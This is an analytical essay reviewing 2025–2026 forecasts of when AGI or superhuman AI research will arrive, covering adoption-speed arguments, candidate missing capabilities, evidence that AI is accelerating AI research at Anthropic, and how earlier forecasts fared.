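The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, all the forecasters expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" at some point in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. By their definition, this is roughly when a company would rather have AI researchers alone than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

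### The case for a slow integration

Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026) that people get dates badly wrong when they mix up the speeds of research, hype and adoption. A new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes far longer. Researchers published the first computational model of a neuron in 1943 and settled on the dominant type in 1960. Deep networks overtook other methods of image recognition only in 2012, and today's language models took another decade. Once a technique is established, though, a gold rush can bring major tweaks every six months or so.

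Brooks's numbers are compatible with very different forecasts. The relevant pace is six months a step if AGI needs only more tweaks to today's language models, but ten to twenty years if it needs a new idea.

Adoption is slow even for software, which costs nothing to copy. Bell Labs began Unix in 1969, and Linux, a free version of it, appeared in 1991. Every computer science student had heard of Linux within five years, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, similarly argued in 2025 that AI is a normal technology whose economic effects will take decades, because companies and institutions have to change how they work before they benefit.

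Karpathy predicted a "decade of agents" in the 2025 interview, disagreeing with people who had promised a year. Agents still couldn't keep learning or use a computer well, among other shortcomings, and Karpathy thought these problems were solvable but difficult. A year later, the evidence is mixed. Programmers rely on coding agents, and the share of freelance projects that agents did as well as a professional rose sixfold in nine months. But no model has yet met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff. One year is too short to test a ten-year forecast, and Karpathy's march of nines would also produce quick early gains, followed by slow progress on rare failures.

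Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), recorded with Kokotajlo, Erdil put the chance of AI that surpasses every human expert before 2029 at around 20%, against more than 50% for Kokotajlo. They differ mainly over whether better AI can keep speeding up AI research when the supply of chips and real-world data is roughly fixed. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 interview, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made almost the reverse of Kokotajlo's argument about engines. They compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which they said involved changes in farming, transport, law, finance and where people lived, as well as more horsepower.

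The best reply to the adoption argument is that an AI company can use its own models for research without waiting for hospitals or banks to reorganize. Patel reports Anthropic's figure that by August 2026 its model Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the heaviest tenth of AI users among the researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 to over $7,000 a day in one summer. If AGI arrives this way, slow adoption elsewhere delays its effects on the economy but not its first appearance. This reply does not address Erdil's doubt about chips.

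The forecasts are hard to compare because each one is about a different event.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | 1 in 3 within a year |
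| Clark | AI that builds its own successor with no human involved | 60% or more by the end of 2028 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | AI that surpasses every human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

### Candidates for a missing part

As Kokotajlo pointed out in 2021, anyone who says that a part is missing has to show that AGI is impossible without it and that researchers are unlikely to find it soon.

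Kokotajlo's example was data efficiency. Researchers had tried for decades to make programs learn from as little data as people do, so it seemed reasonable to expect decades more. Later in 2021, a program called EfficientZero matched human testers on about half of a set of Atari games after two hours of practice at each, though this result covered only simple games. Patel concedes that models still lack basic human abilities to learn. For example, he says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. Kokotajlo expects such weaknesses to disappear once AI does the research, but the AIs doing that research would have to fix weaknesses they share.

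Continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job as a new employee does, may be the most commonly named gap. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so developers have agents keep written notes and read them at the start of the next task. The cluttered chart in Epoch AI's test suggests that these notes are only a partial substitute.

Yann LeCun, whose group built the network that read postal codes, thinks the missing component is a world model, an internal simulation that lets people foresee the results of their actions. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company to build one. A few months earlier, Google DeepMind had presented Genie 3, which generates scenes that a user can explore in real time and keeps them consistent for a few minutes. AGI may not need a separate world model, since models got very good at programming and mathematics without one. Erdil has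 made a forecast that would test the physical side, expecting AI in 2027 that can beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Research judgment is the best-measured gap. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had a model write AI safety research proposals and experienced researchers score them. The study kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers strongly preferred one. Another human researcher would agree with that preference about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, a little over a third of the way from chance (50%) to human level. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by Patel, likewise sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find deep new fields in mathematics.

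Patel replies to Ord that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, so AI research may not need them either. This may be right, but most of the Wrights' rivals did not think they needed a system of control, and they turned out to need one.

### Copies, money and gradual progress

In the historical cases, a system whose parts seemed ready had about a one in five chance of becoming useful within five years. AI differs from those cases in ways that could make the figure too low.

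Once one copy of a program works, a company can run as many as its computers allow, whereas Waymo has to buy and equip every car, and vaccine makers needed factories. But easy copying only speeds up deployment, not the work of getting the first copy to work. The Wrights' rivals could not balance their airplanes, and building more of them would not have solved that problem.

Spending is larger than in any earlier case. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $100 billion a year, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). That is two to three times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel that about a third of the computing power coming online this year is for those two companies. They can sell each version of a model while they work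 on the next, whereas a fusion company has nothing to sell until its plant runs. The money will help most if more chips will produce the missing part, as more separating units produced uranium-235. If AI needs a new idea instead, mRNA in 1993 is the better comparison.

AI has also had no single event comparable to a first flight. The length of software task that models can complete has risen steadily, which gives forecasters a trend to extend, as rocket speeds did before 1957. But no one knows what task length would amount to AGI, whereas people could calculate the speed a missile needed.

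The AI Futures Project has found it hard to choose the task length that would mark an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Its forecasts used METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut the task length required, at 80% reliability, from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. That change and a faster trend moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted whether any finite task length marks the threshold and preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

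### AI that works on AI

None of the earlier systems helped to build itself, but AI models now write code, run experiments and suggest what to try next. Some of the integration may therefore go faster as the models improve.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of this, the skill of designing and interpreting experiments, or "taste". The benchmark has eight open-ended AI research problems. The model under test plans experiments and a fixed coding agent runs them, so differences in programming skill don't affect the result. Each attempt ends after 40 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. A researcher who matches a human expert's score with half the computing counts as having twice the taste. Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

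Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run. Since December 2025 the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. The final scores have not accelerated and are still doubling every 14.6 months. One likely reason is that scores flatten out as an attempt uses more computing, so a slightly better score can correspond to a large saving in computing. So AI is ahead of experts at running a given investigation cheaply, but *TASTE* found it well behind them at choosing which investigation to run.

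More direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where METR spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 reading internal data on models, computing and staff and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did before October 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this, and it attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

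Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, explains why a doubling implies a much larger effect on the researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), progress comes from better software, growing at a rate *s*, and from more training compute, growing at a rate *c*. If compute keeps its old pace and total progress doubles, software has to speed up by a factor of

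$$\frac{2(s+c)-c}{s} = 2+\frac{c}{s}$$

If compute contributes between half as much as software and the same amount, software progress has to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labor, so researchers have to speed up by the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that they need to be four to nine times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff, in informal reports, put it at about twelve.

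The result is very sensitive to METR's starting figure. METR gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up. Lorica notes that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. With 1.4 in place of 2, the same formula gives only about a threefold speed-up of the researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the rest of the assessment.

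Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In a stock market filing in early November, the company said it "may imminently meet" that threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

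METR's estimate was also the largest reason for the AI Futures Project's move to 2027. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI by itself has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. In the model runs that match this speedup, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them extend the same few months of data from one company.

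The disagreement with Erdil is about what happens next. In Cotra's formula, each further tenfold increase in research labor speeds up software progress only about threefold if the supply of chips stays the same. If labor is a poorer substitute for experiments than the formula assumes, adding labor can speed up progress only up to a limit. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the coming year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

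### How the forecasts of 2025 and 2026 turned out

Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026 and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimated that what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

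| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
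| AI solves a famous open math problem | Survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd has used both an ingredients argument and trend extrapolation, which allows a small test of one against the other. In March 2025 Todd argued that four sources of progress would keep working until 2028: larger initial training runs, reinforcement learning, more computing while a model answers, and better scaffolding for agents. All four have kept working so far. Todd also estimated where the trend would lead by the end of 2026 if it continued, and about half of those numbers were too low.

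The trend forecasts failed because the trend changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before, with the change coming in April 2024. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between those implied by the old and new paces. Later evidence still left room for doubt. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as other models on three measures, but a fourth showed no acceleration.

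People who knew the data well also underestimated AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra recalls forecasting in January 2026 that the longest tasks AI could complete would reach 24 hours by December. The long-run trend implied less than 20 hours, but Cotra had raised the figure in case progress was speeding up. By early March a new model had reached around 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative.

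Forecasters who used ingredients arguments were more accurate about what would happen than about when. Aschenbrenner and Todd both named the right sources of progress, but so, in a sense, did Musk in 2015. He had the right parts for a driverless car, but his date was off by years. An ingredients argument doesn't include a date, so a forecaster who wants one has to take it from a trend or from past cases.

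*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, is one of the forecasts that Todd rates as most accurate. It combined existing trends with a mechanism, AI that speeds up AI research. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on its measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised that estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the rapid takeoff that the scenario puts in 2027 would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

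This is limited evidence. Progress sped up during these 18 months, so any bold forecast would have looked good, just as a cautious one would have looked good after the chatbot boom of 2016. The forecasts in Todd's list also cover benchmarks and revenue much more than whole systems that people rely on. Todd and most other forecasters were more cautious about the wider economy, and they were right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by now.
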